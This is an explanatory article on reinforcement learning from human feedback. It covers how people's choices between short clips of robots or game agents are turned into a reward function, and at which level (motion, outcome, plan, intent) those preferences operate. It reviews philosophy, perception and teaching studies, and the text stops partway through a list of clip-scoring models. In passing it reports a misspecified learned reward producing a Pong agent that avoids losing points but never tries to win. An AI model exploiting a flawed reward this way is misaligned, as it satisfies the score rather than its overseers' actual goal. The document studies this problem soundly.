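# Human feedback on agent behaviour: judging motion, task outcome, plan or intent

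## Learning from comparisons, and the levels at which behaviour can be described

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the behaviour of a robot or software agent, and the agent learns from their judgements. Usually, a person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the one they prefer, without anyone writing down what good behaviour is or demonstrating it. A computer uses hundreds or thousands of these choices to fit a numerical score for behaviour, and the agent then practises until it scores well. Many people know the method from chatbots, but researchers also use it to train robots and game-playing agents.

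Someone who prefers one clip of a robot to another may like how smoothly the arm moves, what the robot gets done, the order in which it does the job, or what it seems to be trying to do. Engineers can't tell which from the choice alone. If they treat a judgement about smoothness as one about the goal, they may train the agent towards something nobody asked for.

### States, actions and rewards

When a robot carries a full cup of tea from the kitchen worktop to the table, the kitchen is in some state at each instant, described by the angles of the robot's joints, the position of the cup and the amount of tea in it. The robot takes an action, such as a small turn of the elbow, and the kitchen enters a new state. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines a trajectory as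 the whole run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H)$, and a segment, or clip, as an unbroken stretch of it. A reward function gives each step a number, $r(s,a)$, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of these numbers.

Rewards can be rare. Suppose the robot earns 1 on the step that puts the full cup on the table, and 0 on every other step. A robot standing at the table with a full cup is still in a better state than one facing the wrong wall, because it is nearly done. The two states differ in value, which is the total future reward to expect from a state if the agent acts well from there on. Most versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a state from which success is certain has a value of about 0.90 if success is ten steps away and about 0.37 if it is a hundred steps away.

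In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the running example in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), the state is the picture on the screen and the reward is the score. Cleaning a table or scrambling an egg has no score, so the reward would have to be some formula over the robot's sensor readings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who give these two examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, warn that a simple formula that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that maximises the formula without satisfying anyone. People cannot always demonstrate the task instead, because they may be unable to steer a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that demonstrations do not in general determine the reward function behind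 them.

### From a comparison to a reward function

Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips instead. Their procedure taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, and it is still the usual starting point. The person sees two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and can prefer either one, call them equally good, or decline to compare them. The program stores each comparison as a pair of weights, $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$. A clear choice puts all the weight on the chosen clip, and a tie puts half on each. The program discards pairs that the person declined to compare.

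To learn from these answers the program needs an assumption about how a person's reward function shows up in their choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for contests between pairs. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the clips and $\hat r$ for the current estimate of the reward function. Then the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

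$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

In words: add up the estimated rewards inside each clip, exponentiate the two sums, and take the first clip's share of the total.

Suppose the estimated rewards add up to 3 for a clip of the robot carrying the cup level and 2 for a clip in which the cup sways. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1 and $e^2$ about 7.4, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers the level clip is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. This chance depends only on the gap between the sums, so sums of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, while a gap of 3 would give 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

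The program then changes $\hat r$ to bring these probabilities into line with the answers. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$-\mu(1)\log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) - \mu(2)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1).$$

If the person in the example picks the level clip, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. It is about 1.31 if they pick the swaying clip and 0.81 if they call it a tie. A surprising answer therefore changes the estimate more than an expected one. People also sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps all predictions at 0.95.

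Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the sum of estimated rewards.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and sends them to the person.
3. The program refits the reward estimate to all the answers collected so far.

The person therefore keeps judging new behaviour as the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward estimates on different samples of the answers and sent the person the pairs on which the estimates disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the agent perform worse.

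The formula does not show how reward is distributed within a clip. A sum of 3 may come from six steps worth 0.5 each or from a single step worth 3, and only the pattern over many comparisons can distinguish the two. The formula also leaves out what happens after the clip. If the only reward comes at the table, a clip that stops just short of it and a clip of the robot facing the wall both sum to 0, so the predicted split is fifty-fifty. This is one reason researchers have proposed other preference models, based on state value or on regret (how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones). Finally, the formula does not include the person's reason for choosing. The level clip and the swaying clip differ in how the cup moves, but the person who chose between them may have been thinking about the carpet.

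### One movement, many descriptions

An earlier version of this problem appears in the philosophy of action. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) imagines a man working the handle of a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling the supply of a house and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe asks whether these are several actions or one. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, reads her as answering that there is one action under a series of descriptions.

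In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, the man may also be tapping out a rhythm and throwing an odd shadow on a rock, and he can do both without intending to. The word "because" links the descriptions of what he does intentionally. He moves his arm because he is operating the pump, and he operates the pump because he is getting water to the house. Anscombe orders these descriptions so that each gives the intention behind the one before it.

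We can describe what the kitchen robot is doing in a similar series: it is swinging its arm through an arc, taking a cup across the room, putting tea on the table, and serving someone breakfast. These four kinds of description are enough here, although Anscombe's series can always be divided more finely.

Motion is how the robot and the things it handles move: the speed, the smoothness, the tilt of the cup, the distance from bystanders. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2022), in *Relative Behavioral Attributes*, represent qualities of this sort with a function that takes a quality and a trajectory and returns a number for how strongly the trajectory shows the quality. Motion in this sense is a short list of such numbers. The list has to be short because a complete record of every joint angle and cup position, though it would also describe the motion, would determine nearly everything else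 about the run and leave little reason to distinguish motion from outcome.

The outcome is what is true when the run ends, such as whether the cup is on the table, whether it is full and whether the floor is dry. If the states record enough, the outcome depends only on the final state $s_H$. A spill counts because the puddle is still there at the end, but a near miss doesn't because it leaves no trace. Slowness is a borderline case that counts only through its effects, such as cold tea.

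A plan is an ordered choice of subgoals or skills. A skill is a reusable stretch of behaviour with a recognisable purpose; Guan and colleagues give the examples of changing lane, taking a step and picking up an object. The robot's plan might be to grasp the cup, cross the kitchen and set the cup down. To get the plan from the trajectory, somebody has to divide the trajectory into pieces and name them, and two people may divide it differently. Once they agree on how to divide it, the trajectory also determines the plan, at least as the robot carried it out. The trajectory does not show what the robot would have done if there had been no room on the table.

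Intent is the goal or reason for the behaviour. In a robot, this can simply be the instruction it is executing or the reward function its engineers trained it on. Intent is not a function of the trajectory, because two different goals can produce the same trajectory. Suppose one robot is instructed to bring Ana her tea, and another is instructed to clear the worktop by moving whatever is on it to the table. If Ana is sitting at the table and her full cup is the only thing on the worktop, the two robots can pass through exactly the same states with exactly the same actions. If Ana were on the sofa instead, the first robot would take the cup to her there, while the second would still move it to the table.

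Anscombe gives a similar human example. The man at the pump may know that the water is poisoned and yet say that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His arm moves just as it would if he meant to poison someone. She also makes a much stronger claim, that no extra feature present at the time of an action makes it intentional. Speaks finds her argument for this dense and doubts that it reaches very far. It may work against purely physical features of the person, but an intention that causes the movement in the right way might still be a feature that makes the action intentional. The point about trajectories holds whoever is right, because it requires only that the record of states and actions can be the same while the goal differs. If the state included the robot's own memory, with the instruction written in it, the goal could be read from the record, but a person watching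 a clip of the robot in the kitchen can't see that memory.

In this field, "intent" can also mean the purpose behind a piece of feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback that evaluates what a household robot did, instructs it to do something else, or describes a general rule, such as always using a special cleaner on a certain kind of wood. It also includes feedback given without any purpose, such as a grimace.

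### A test for the level of a preference

It is easy to say that someone cares about the outcome or about the motion. To give this a definite sense, let $d(\tau)$ be the description of a trajectory at some level. A person holds a preference at that level only if they rank as equal any two behaviours that have the same description there:

$$d(\tau) = d(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; \tau \sim \tau'.$$

The reasoning is simple. If the description contains everything the person cares about, then two behaviours that share it leave nothing to choose between.

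Consider four runs of the kitchen robot.

- Run 1: the robot picks up the cup, crosses the kitchen at an even pace with the cup level, and sets it on the table. The cup is full and the floor is dry.
- Run 2: the robot takes the same steps in the same order, but it stops and starts and the cup sways. By luck nothing spills.
- Run 3: the robot moves as evenly as in run 1, but halfway across it puts the cup down on a sideboard and picks it up again. The cup arrives full.
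- Run 4: the robot does exactly what it did in run 1, but the cup has a crack in it, and half the tea is on the floor by the end.

Someone who only wants their tea ranks the first three runs as equal and run 4 below them. Runs 1, 2 and 3 share an outcome, so this preference passes the test at the level of outcome. It fails at the levels of motion and plan, because runs 1 and 4 share both and the person does not rank them equal. An engineer tuning the arm might rank runs 1, 3 and 4 as equal and run 2 below them, which is a preference about motion. An inspector who objects to cups on the sideboard, and to nothing else, would rank runs 1, 2 and 4 as equal and run 3 below them.

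Most owners would probably prefer run 1 to run 2, and would certainly prefer it to run 4. Together, these two preferences fail the test at all three levels. Runs 1 and 2 have the same outcome, so outcome alone cannot explain the first preference. Runs 1 and 4 have the same motion and the same plan, so neither of those alone can explain the second. The preferences do pass the test on a description that combines outcome and motion, and some methods factor preferences by level in this way. Failing at all three levels therefore shows only that no single level fully explains the preferences.

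Intent needs separate handling because the things to rank are trajectories paired with goals. Ana may well prefer the robot that was bringing her tea to the robot that was clearing the worktop, but the two recordings are identical, so no comparison of clips can reveal this preference. A preference based purely on intent would also have to rank every attempt to serve her equally, including the one with the cracked cup, and few people have such preferences.

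A single strict preference between matched runs is enough to fail a level, if the person means it, but no number of ties proves that a level passes, because the next pair might break the pattern. Real answers are also noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a tie means that people split evenly, so an experimenter has to show matched pairs many times and check whether the answers favour one side. Refusing to compare two clips is not a tie. A preference that passes at a coarse level also passes at every finer one, so the informative answer is the coarsest description that passes. For example, someone who cares only about outcome also ranks as equal any two runs that match in both outcome and motion.

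The pairs that a training program picks are rarely matched like this. If the owner compares run 1 with a run in which the robot lurched and spilled the tea, the choice is obvious, but it is equally consistent with caring about motion and caring about outcome. One remedy is to ask the owner why. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a robotics paper from October 2026, describes a method that still learns from preferences between trajectories but adds labels for why a behaviour is preferable, with criteria that include safety, smoothness, predictability and traversability.

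Smoothness describes motion. Traversability, whether the robot can get across the ground ahead, affects the choice of route, so it is closer to the plan. Safety could describe either motion or outcome, depending on whether the person objects to the risk itself or only to an accident.

The level of a preference also affects what sort of reward function can express it. A preference about outcome needs only a reward on the last step. Smoothness can't be judged from a single instant, so the state has to include speeds or a few recent frames; for video games, Christiano and colleagues computed the reward from the last four observations. For a preference about the plan, the reward function can also need a memory of the run so far. For example, if the owner wants the robot to check that there is room on the table before it fetches the cup, nothing in the kitchen shows whether it has checked when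 it lifts the cup. Christiano and colleagues mention a network that reads the whole sequence as one possibility.

### Level of description and length of clip

The length of a clip does not determine the level at which a person judges the behaviour in it. Someone can watch ten minutes of a robot at work and object only to its jerkiness, or judge the outcome from a single frame that shows a full cup on the table and a dry floor. Features of motion also differ in how long they last. Guan and colleagues note that the step size of a walking robot belongs to a particular moment, while the softness of its movement extends over many.

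Surveys of the field make a similar distinction. Kaufmann and colleagues use "granularity" for whether feedback concerns a step, a segment or a whole episode, and "abstraction" for whether it concerns raw behaviour or some feature of it. Metz and colleagues likewise list temporal granularity and content level as separate dimensions. Neither scheme contains the four levels used here, but both allow feedback about a general feature of behaviour to be based on a very short stretch of it.

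Clip length does limit what a person can see. If a thirty-second run of a robot carrying a cup to a table is cut into clips of a second and a half, perhaps one of the twenty shows the cup reaching the table. When one clip is drawn at random from each of two such runs, about nine times in ten neither shows the outcome. The person still has to answer, and can only judge the motion or guess what comes next. The clips also usually begin from different states, so one may open with the robot already at the table. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these different starting states make the answers harder to interpret.

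Christiano and colleagues kept clips short to get more comparisons from the time people spent judging. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier researchers, who had asked people to compare whole trajectories, in less than ten times the human time. Each answer took three to five seconds. Longer stretches give people more context, as Kaufmann and colleagues observe, but make it harder to work out which part of the behaviour led to the judgement.

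### Agents with an upper and a lower level

Plans are easiest to find in an agent that makes them explicitly. In a hierarchical policy, an upper level chooses a subgoal or skill based on the task and the scene, and a lower level produces the movements that carry it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how this reduces the number of decisions the upper level has to make, using the example of a drone on a thirty-second mission. A controller that acts every 0.03 seconds has to choose a thousand actions, while an upper level that picks a subgoal every three seconds makes ten decisions. Many recent robots work this way. In the systems compared in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a model that handles both images and text issues subgoals in plain language, a second model turns each one into arm movements, and a stopping rule returns control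 to the first model after a fixed time or when a detector finds that the subgoal is complete. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a drawback of this division with a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle.

The upper level's choices suit human feedback because they are in terms people can follow. Hardly anyone can judge a list of forces at the joints, but a person can object to "reach the stairs" or "descend to the first floor", which are Klissarov and colleagues' examples. However, the list of subgoals records only what the upper level called for. Hu and colleagues found that a lower-level model with extra training on simulated demonstrations did worst of those they tried, especially on long tasks, probably because it had become worse at following instructions. When the lower level follows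 instructions poorly, a person who reads the subgoals and a person who watches the arm may be judging different plans.

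## The level at which people perceive, teach and judge behaviour

Someone watching a robot arm sees it fetch a cup, not the angles of its joints. But seeing behaviour in terms of goals doesn't mean judging it only by whether the goal is met, so an engineer can't safely assume that viewers' verdicts are about goals. A father who sees his daughter laying the table may still wince at the clatter of the plates. How people divide up behaviour, how they teach it and which behaviour they prefer are separate matters, and most of the evidence concerns perception and teaching, with much less on preference.

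### How viewers divide up what they see

In the early 1970s the psychologist Darren Newtson devised a measure of how people divide up behaviour, which psychologists call event segmentation. Viewers watch a film and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and another has begun. Newtson (1977) describes two early experiments in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*. In the first, he asked some viewers to mark the smallest actions that seemed natural and meaningful, and others to mark the largest. Those who marked the smallest actions were more confident in their judgements of the person on film and more inclined to explain his behaviour by his character. In the second, viewers watched someone assemble a model of a molecule. Those who saw a version with thirty seconds of unexpected behaviour marked smaller actions afterwards.

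Money had the opposite effect. Newtson showed sixty men a film of someone building a structure from a construction toy against the clock, and promised some of them $2 if the builder finished in time. Those men marked about 12 actions on average, compared with 22 for men promised 25 cents and 21 for men promised nothing. Newtson thought the cause was more likely arousal than attention to the outcome, because bursts of noise had a similar but weaker effect in his next experiment.

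The marks are fairly stable. Newtson had 57 people segment eight short films twice, five weeks apart. The number of units a person marked the first time correlated with the number the second time at between 0.63 and 0.85, depending on the instructions. Viewers also agree with one another about the most noticeable boundaries. *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts* asked people to rate the strength of boundaries that another group had marked in films. They rated a boundary as stronger when more viewers had marked it.

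Small units of behaviour fit inside large ones. Zacks and Tversky (2001), in *Event structure in perception and conception*, compare events with objects, which also have parts. *The Shape of Action* (Hard, Recchia and Tversky, 2011) summarises several experiments in which people segmented the same film twice, once coarsely and once finely, and the two sets of units formed a hierarchy. Viewers in *IBES*, a study of how people turn films into instructions, divided a film about a notebook into 4.6 coarse units or 12.0 fine ones on average, and a film about a pump into 6.1 or 18.1.

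Kurby and Zacks (2019), in *Age Differences in the Perception of Goal Structure in Everyday Activity*, tested whether these units follow the actor's goals. They used recordings of 32 younger and 31 older adults who had watched films of people pitching a tent, planting window boxes and doing laundry. Each viewer segmented each film coarsely and finely, and described every unit aloud. Separately, coders divided the films into basic acts, such as attaching one corner of a tarpaulin; subgoals, such as securing the tarpaulin; and groups of subgoals, such as putting the tarpaulin on the tent. They also identified the decisive act that achieves each subgoal, such as attaching the last corner. Kurby and Zacks then calculated how much the odds that a viewer would press the button in a given second of film changed when the actor completed each kind of unit in that second.

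| What the actor completes | Odds of a fine boundary | Odds of a coarse boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A minor basic act | × 1.19 | × 0.70 |
| A decisive act | × 1.54 | × 1.57 |
| A subgoal | × 1.27 | × 0.79 (not significant) |
| A group of subgoals | × 1.87 | × 8.19 |

When the actor finished a group of subgoals, the odds of a coarse boundary rose about eightfold. The end of a minor act made a coarse boundary less likely and a fine one slightly more likely. The spoken descriptions fit this pattern, with people mentioning subgoals more often when marking coarse units and basic acts more often when marking fine ones. Older adults followed the goals less closely. Among them, the end of a minor act did not predict a fine boundary, so the choice of judges may matter as well as the choice of film.

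These results are good evidence that people can see both subgoals and basic acts in the same film, but not that they favour either, because the experimenters told viewers which to look for. Newtson also asked some viewers to use whatever units felt natural. On two of his eight films, they marked about as many units as people who were looking for the largest ones, but on the other six the numbers differed. A coarse boundary may mark the end of something higher in the hierarchy, or it may just be hard to miss. The researchers who studied boundary strength acknowledge that these two possibilities are difficult to separate.

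The coders' timings suggest that short clips used to train agents may end before a subgoal is complete. Depending on the film, the basic acts lasted 2.3 to 5.0 seconds on average, the subgoals 6.5 to 15.8 seconds and the groups of subgoals 37 to 53 seconds. Christiano and colleagues' clips lasted one to two seconds. Simulated robots may move faster than people doing laundry, but at the pace of these films a typical clip would end before the actor had attached one corner of the tarpaulin. A viewer who thinks in subgoals would have to infer the subgoal from something other than the clip.

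Another of Newtson's experiments suggests that people miss much of the motion within an action. He cut gaps of a sixth to half a second into nine short films and asked 21 people to press a button wherever something was missing. They noticed gaps at the boundaries between actions more often than gaps in the middle of an action, where longer gaps were no easier to notice. People may pay less attention to a movement once they have recognised it. Gaps at boundaries could also be easier to notice because they leave a bigger jump on the screen, since Newtson found that the body's position changes more between one boundary and the next than between other moments equally far apart.

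People can also use motion to estimate an outcome they never see. Newtson filmed archers from the side, with the target out of shot, and had 58 people rate their skill. The archers' instructor had told him how often each one hit a target at sixty yards. For the four archers at the extremes, who hit the target at least three-quarters of the time or at most a quarter, the ratings correlated with actual skill at 0.52 on average. The viewers couldn't reliably tell the middling archers apart. Newtson then showed other people only still pictures, taken at the moments where the best judges had marked boundaries, and the correlation was 0.51.

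It is hard to tell from a viewer's judgement which level of behaviour they care about. In the archer example, a viewer who prefers the clip with the steadier draw may like steadiness itself, or may want the arrow to hit the target and take the steady draw as a sign that it will.

### Describing an action by its purpose or its details

The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory to describe when people think about an action's purpose and when they think about its details. Someone drinking coffee, for example, might say they are waking themselves up or lifting a cup to their lips. People tend to describe why they are acting, and they keep to that description as long as it lets them carry the action out. If the action goes badly, they switch to describing how they are doing it. Rewards, competition and an audience encourage people to think about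 the purpose.

Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues tested part of this in *The Emergence of Action* (1984) by having some people drink coffee from an ordinary cup and others from a cup that weights had made awkward to lift. The people with the awkward cup thought more about details such as lifting and swallowing. They were also more willing to accept a new description of what they were doing when the experimenters suggested one, such as that they were seeking stimulation. People who had shifted their attention to the details could therefore end up with a different purpose in mind from the one they started with.

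The theory concerns how people describe their own actions, whereas a person judging a robot is watching another's. Viewers of Newtson's molecule film marked finer units after the actor did something unexpected, which suggests that something similar happens when people watch others. If the same is true of people who train agents, they should attend to a robot's grip while it still fumbles, and to where it puts the cup once it usually succeeds. A reward estimate fitted to all their answers would then mix judgements of motion with judgements of outcome, even though the trainers never changed their minds about anything. This is a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by asking trainers for their reasons at different stages of training.

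### What infants copy

Imitation shows more directly which parts of an action people treat as important, because they can copy some parts and drop others. In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals* (Carpenter, Call and Tomasello, 2005), infants watched an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. For some infants, the adult ended by putting the mouse into a toy house. For others, there was no house and the mouse stopped in the same place. Infants of both ages usually just put the mouse in the house when there was one, ignoring the hopping and the noises. They were more likely to copy the hopping and the noises when there was no house. Carpenter and colleagues think the infants saw getting the mouse into the house as the adult's goal when there was a house, and the movement itself as the goal when there wasn't.

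Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis found a similar pattern in older children in *Imitation of Gestures in Children Is Goal-Directed* (2000). An adult touched one of her ears, sometimes reaching across her body to do it, and preschool children tried to copy her. When she reached across, the children often touched the correct ear with the wrong hand. They made far fewer of these mistakes when she always touched the same ear. It seems they could attend to the hand when they didn't have to keep track of which ear to touch.

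Infants also take account of whether the adult could have done otherwise. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp with her forehead. About two-thirds of the infants copied this when her hands had been free, but only about a fifth did when she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. *Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) confirmed the effect in younger infants, using a toy animal that took a particular route to an end point. The infants copied the action more often when the adult had chosen it freely than when a barrier had left no alternative. The same movement can therefore count as part of the goal or only as a means to it, depending on whether the adult had an alternative.

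By 18 months, children will also often do what they have seen an adult try and fail to do. This is evidence that they recognise what the adult intended, because they never saw the adult succeed. Schwier and colleagues review one study in which twelve-month-olds did not do this. They point out that the task is harder than copying an adult who puts a mouse in a house, because the child first has to imagine the result.

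The imitation experiments support the view that a visible end point tends to draw attention away from the movement, and that imitators copy the movement when there is no end point. This is narrower than the claim that people judge outcomes. A clip that stops before the robot reaches the table resembles the mat with no house on it, but an adult judge usually knows more than the clip shows. If the engineer has said that the robot is supposed to bring tea to the table, the judge has the table in mind even when it is off the screen.

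The infants show what they take the adult to be doing, not what they would like the mouse to do. To measure preference, an experimenter could show adults two runs in which the mouse ends up in the house, one with hopping and one without, and ask which they prefer.

### Teaching a machine

Unlike viewers, teachers want to change what the learner does next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot cook to bake a cake. The trainers could reward or punish the robot at any time, and they could attach a reward to a particular object. The learning program treated every reward as a grade for what the robot had just done, but many trainers rewarded objects that the robot had not yet touched, apparently to tell it what to use next. When Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to direct the robot's attention to an object, the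 robot learned better.

A reward for an untouched bowl is closer to an instruction about the plan than to a judgement of motion or outcome. A program that treats it as praise for the last action will credit whatever the robot was doing at the time. Corrections also raise the question of what the person meant to communicate.

In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) studied how demanding different forms of feedback are. They recruited 150 people online and analysed data from 144 after discarding incomplete and duplicate entries. Half worked with a game in which a spacecraft has to land upright between two flags, and the other half with photo captions. In the landing game, each person gave feedback in four ways: flying the craft themselves, giving a recorded flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing the better of two flights, and using a slider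 to select the best part of a single flight.

People rated selecting the best part as more effortful, more frustrating and harder to use than any other method, and it took them the longest. Choosing between two flights took longer than flying or giving a thumbs-up, and people were less sure of their answers. They still ranked it second, behind flying and ahead of the thumbs, with the slider last. In the caption task, people preferred the thumbs to every other method, so the ranking depends on the task.

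Koppol and colleagues had expected effort to rise with the number of possible answers. A comparison of two flights has two answers. If a flight has $T$ steps and a person can mark any of them as good, there are $2^T$ answers, or 1,024 for a ten-step flight. That large number may not explain the trouble with the slider, because a slider that selects one unbroken stretch of a ten-step flight has only 55 possible settings. Flying fits the expectation even less well. With four controls there are $4^{10}$ ways to fly ten steps, more than a million, yet people found flying one of the easiest methods. Koppol and colleagues suggest that pilots take mental shortcuts and never consider most of the flights they could make.

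Their other measure of effort did not agree with the ratings. While giving feedback, people also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and slower presses should indicate more mental effort. In the landing game, people pressed more slowly while flying than while giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, although they didn't rate flying as significantly harder. In the caption task, they pressed fastest during the activity they rated hardest, selecting the parts of a photograph that best justified its caption. Koppol and colleagues think people may have taken longer over the difficult questions and so had more chances to watch the circle.

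The slider result is the useful one for the question of levels. A comparison leaves the program to work out which part of the behaviour the person liked. Asking the person to point to that part would solve the problem, but people find this hard. They may still have views about the parts. For example, someone can dislike a landing because of a wobble halfway down but struggle to say where the wobble began.

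Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2*, let teachers decide how finely to divide a task. Sixteen people taught a robot arm, by guiding it by hand, to take a carton of milk or yogurt out of a box and put it on a supermarket shelf. The robot could grasp the carton in the box only from above but had to hold it from the side to put it on the shelf, so it had to set the carton down on a table and pick it up again. Each person taught the task both by demonstrating it in a single run and by a second method, in which they could insert a marker wherever they felt a step had ended. They could then have the robot repeat the steps that had gone well and demonstrate again from that point.

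Eight of the sixteen participants preferred to teach in steps, six preferred the single run and two liked both. One participant said that teaching in steps was how they would explain the task to another person, and another liked being able to save their work. But one found it more satisfying to get the whole "choreography" right in a single movement. The single run was less tiring physically. Participants rated teaching in steps as putting them under less time pressure, although the paper's conclusion first reports a lower demand on their time and later a higher one. The ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly, even though three people had trouble deciding where to put the markers.

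It is less clear which method taught the robot better. Ten people did better with steps, five with the single run, and one equally well with both. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten. The overall scores did not differ significantly either. But the robot moved more smoothly after people taught it in steps, so how they divided the task affected the motion as well as the plan.

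The participants' markers often fell at the end of one of the ten steps on the researchers' own list, which the participants had not been shown. Ajanović and colleagues also compared one person's markers with the segments produced by an automatic program. The person had divided the demonstration by the purpose of each movement, but the program put part of the reach for the carton in the same segment as part of its placement on the shelf, because the arm was in a similar position both times. This result agrees with the film experiments and extends their finding from watching an action to teaching one.

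The preferences that Koppol and colleagues and Ajanović and colleagues recorded are about ways of teaching, so they don't show how people want a robot to behave. Someone who likes to teach the restocking task in ten steps may care only that the carton ends up on the shelf, and would be happy with a robot that did it in six. Someone who prefers to teach it in one run may care a lot about how the robot handles the carton.

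Free comment comes closer to showing what people care about than most forms of feedback, in which the engineer decides in advance what the person can say. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* (Bıyık, 2025) describes a method from Bıyık's own research group that learns from remarks in ordinary language, such as a request to cut a dessert into larger slices. The person needs to watch only one run, so the method takes almost half the time that comparisons do. It also treats the person's choice of what to comment on as evidence, since someone who mentions the size of the slices and not the amount of syrup probably cares more about the size. Researchers could study the level of people's preferences directly by counting how many of these remarks concern motion, outcome, plan or intent. They would need to include runs that go well, because a person who has just watched a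 robot drop the dessert will probably talk about its grip.

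## What people express when they compare short clips

Most training programs collect only people's choices between clips, so engineers have to infer the reason for each choice. The standard formula assumes that people pick the clip with more reward. Experiments suggest that people also care about what is likely to happen after the clip ends, although the best evidence comes from a small grid world whose rules the participants had only just learned.

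### The clips of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors who knew nothing about the method read a one- or two-sentence task description and then compared clips, 700 pairs for a robot task and 5,500 for a game. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers judged the clips instead. The robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the task's own reward function. The games were harder, but the program learned a good deal on most of them, and on some it matched or beat ordinary training. Each result with a human judge comes from a single training run.

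The researchers then acted as judges for three behaviours that had no reward function. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, another robot learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300.

Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with those of a program that always picked the clip with more reward. The human answers were usually a little less useful. On the robot tasks they were between half as efficient as the program's answers and equally efficient, and on the games they often worked about as well as 40% fewer of the program's answers. But people did better than the program at teaching a four-legged robot to walk, apparently because the instructions had asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The agent also learned more from people in Enduro, because they tended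 to favour any progress towards overtaking another car, while the program gave no credit for attempts that fell short.

Enduro is some evidence that people look ahead. Another result from the same experiments is weaker evidence than it seems. Simulated robots trained with 1,400 answers did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was higher for any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. Those answers came from an artificial judge that considered nothing beyond the end of the clip, so human foresight can't explain the result. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, nevertheless cite it as a sign that people choose with future rewards in mind.

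Christiano and colleagues' robots learned much less from single frames than from clips. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, while beyond a certain length the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range, which lasted one to two seconds. This is a sensible use of the judges' time, but it doesn't establish that a second or two is enough to judge what an agent is achieving. In the puzzle game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing.

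More recent researchers have also found short clips hard to judge. In the human study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of simulated robots. The researchers limited clips to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to assess the behaviour, while much longer clips tend to make it harder to fit a reward function. They used 50-step clips only for a reaching task that normally lasts 50 steps.

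Judges are also limited to what they can see. The standard reward functions for Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, and the researchers removed these penalties because the forces aren't visible in a video. Judges can't comment on behaviour that the agent hasn't produced yet, either. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the artificial judge's answers at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on and on.

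### Four ways to score a clip

A preference model computes a score for each clip from the person's reward function. It then turns the two scores into the probability that the person prefers one clip to the other, usually by putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed rewards.

The disagreement is mostly about the score. The clip runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$. $V^*(s)$ is the value of a state, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible.

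- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards inside the clip, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$. This is the score that Christiano and colleagues assumed.
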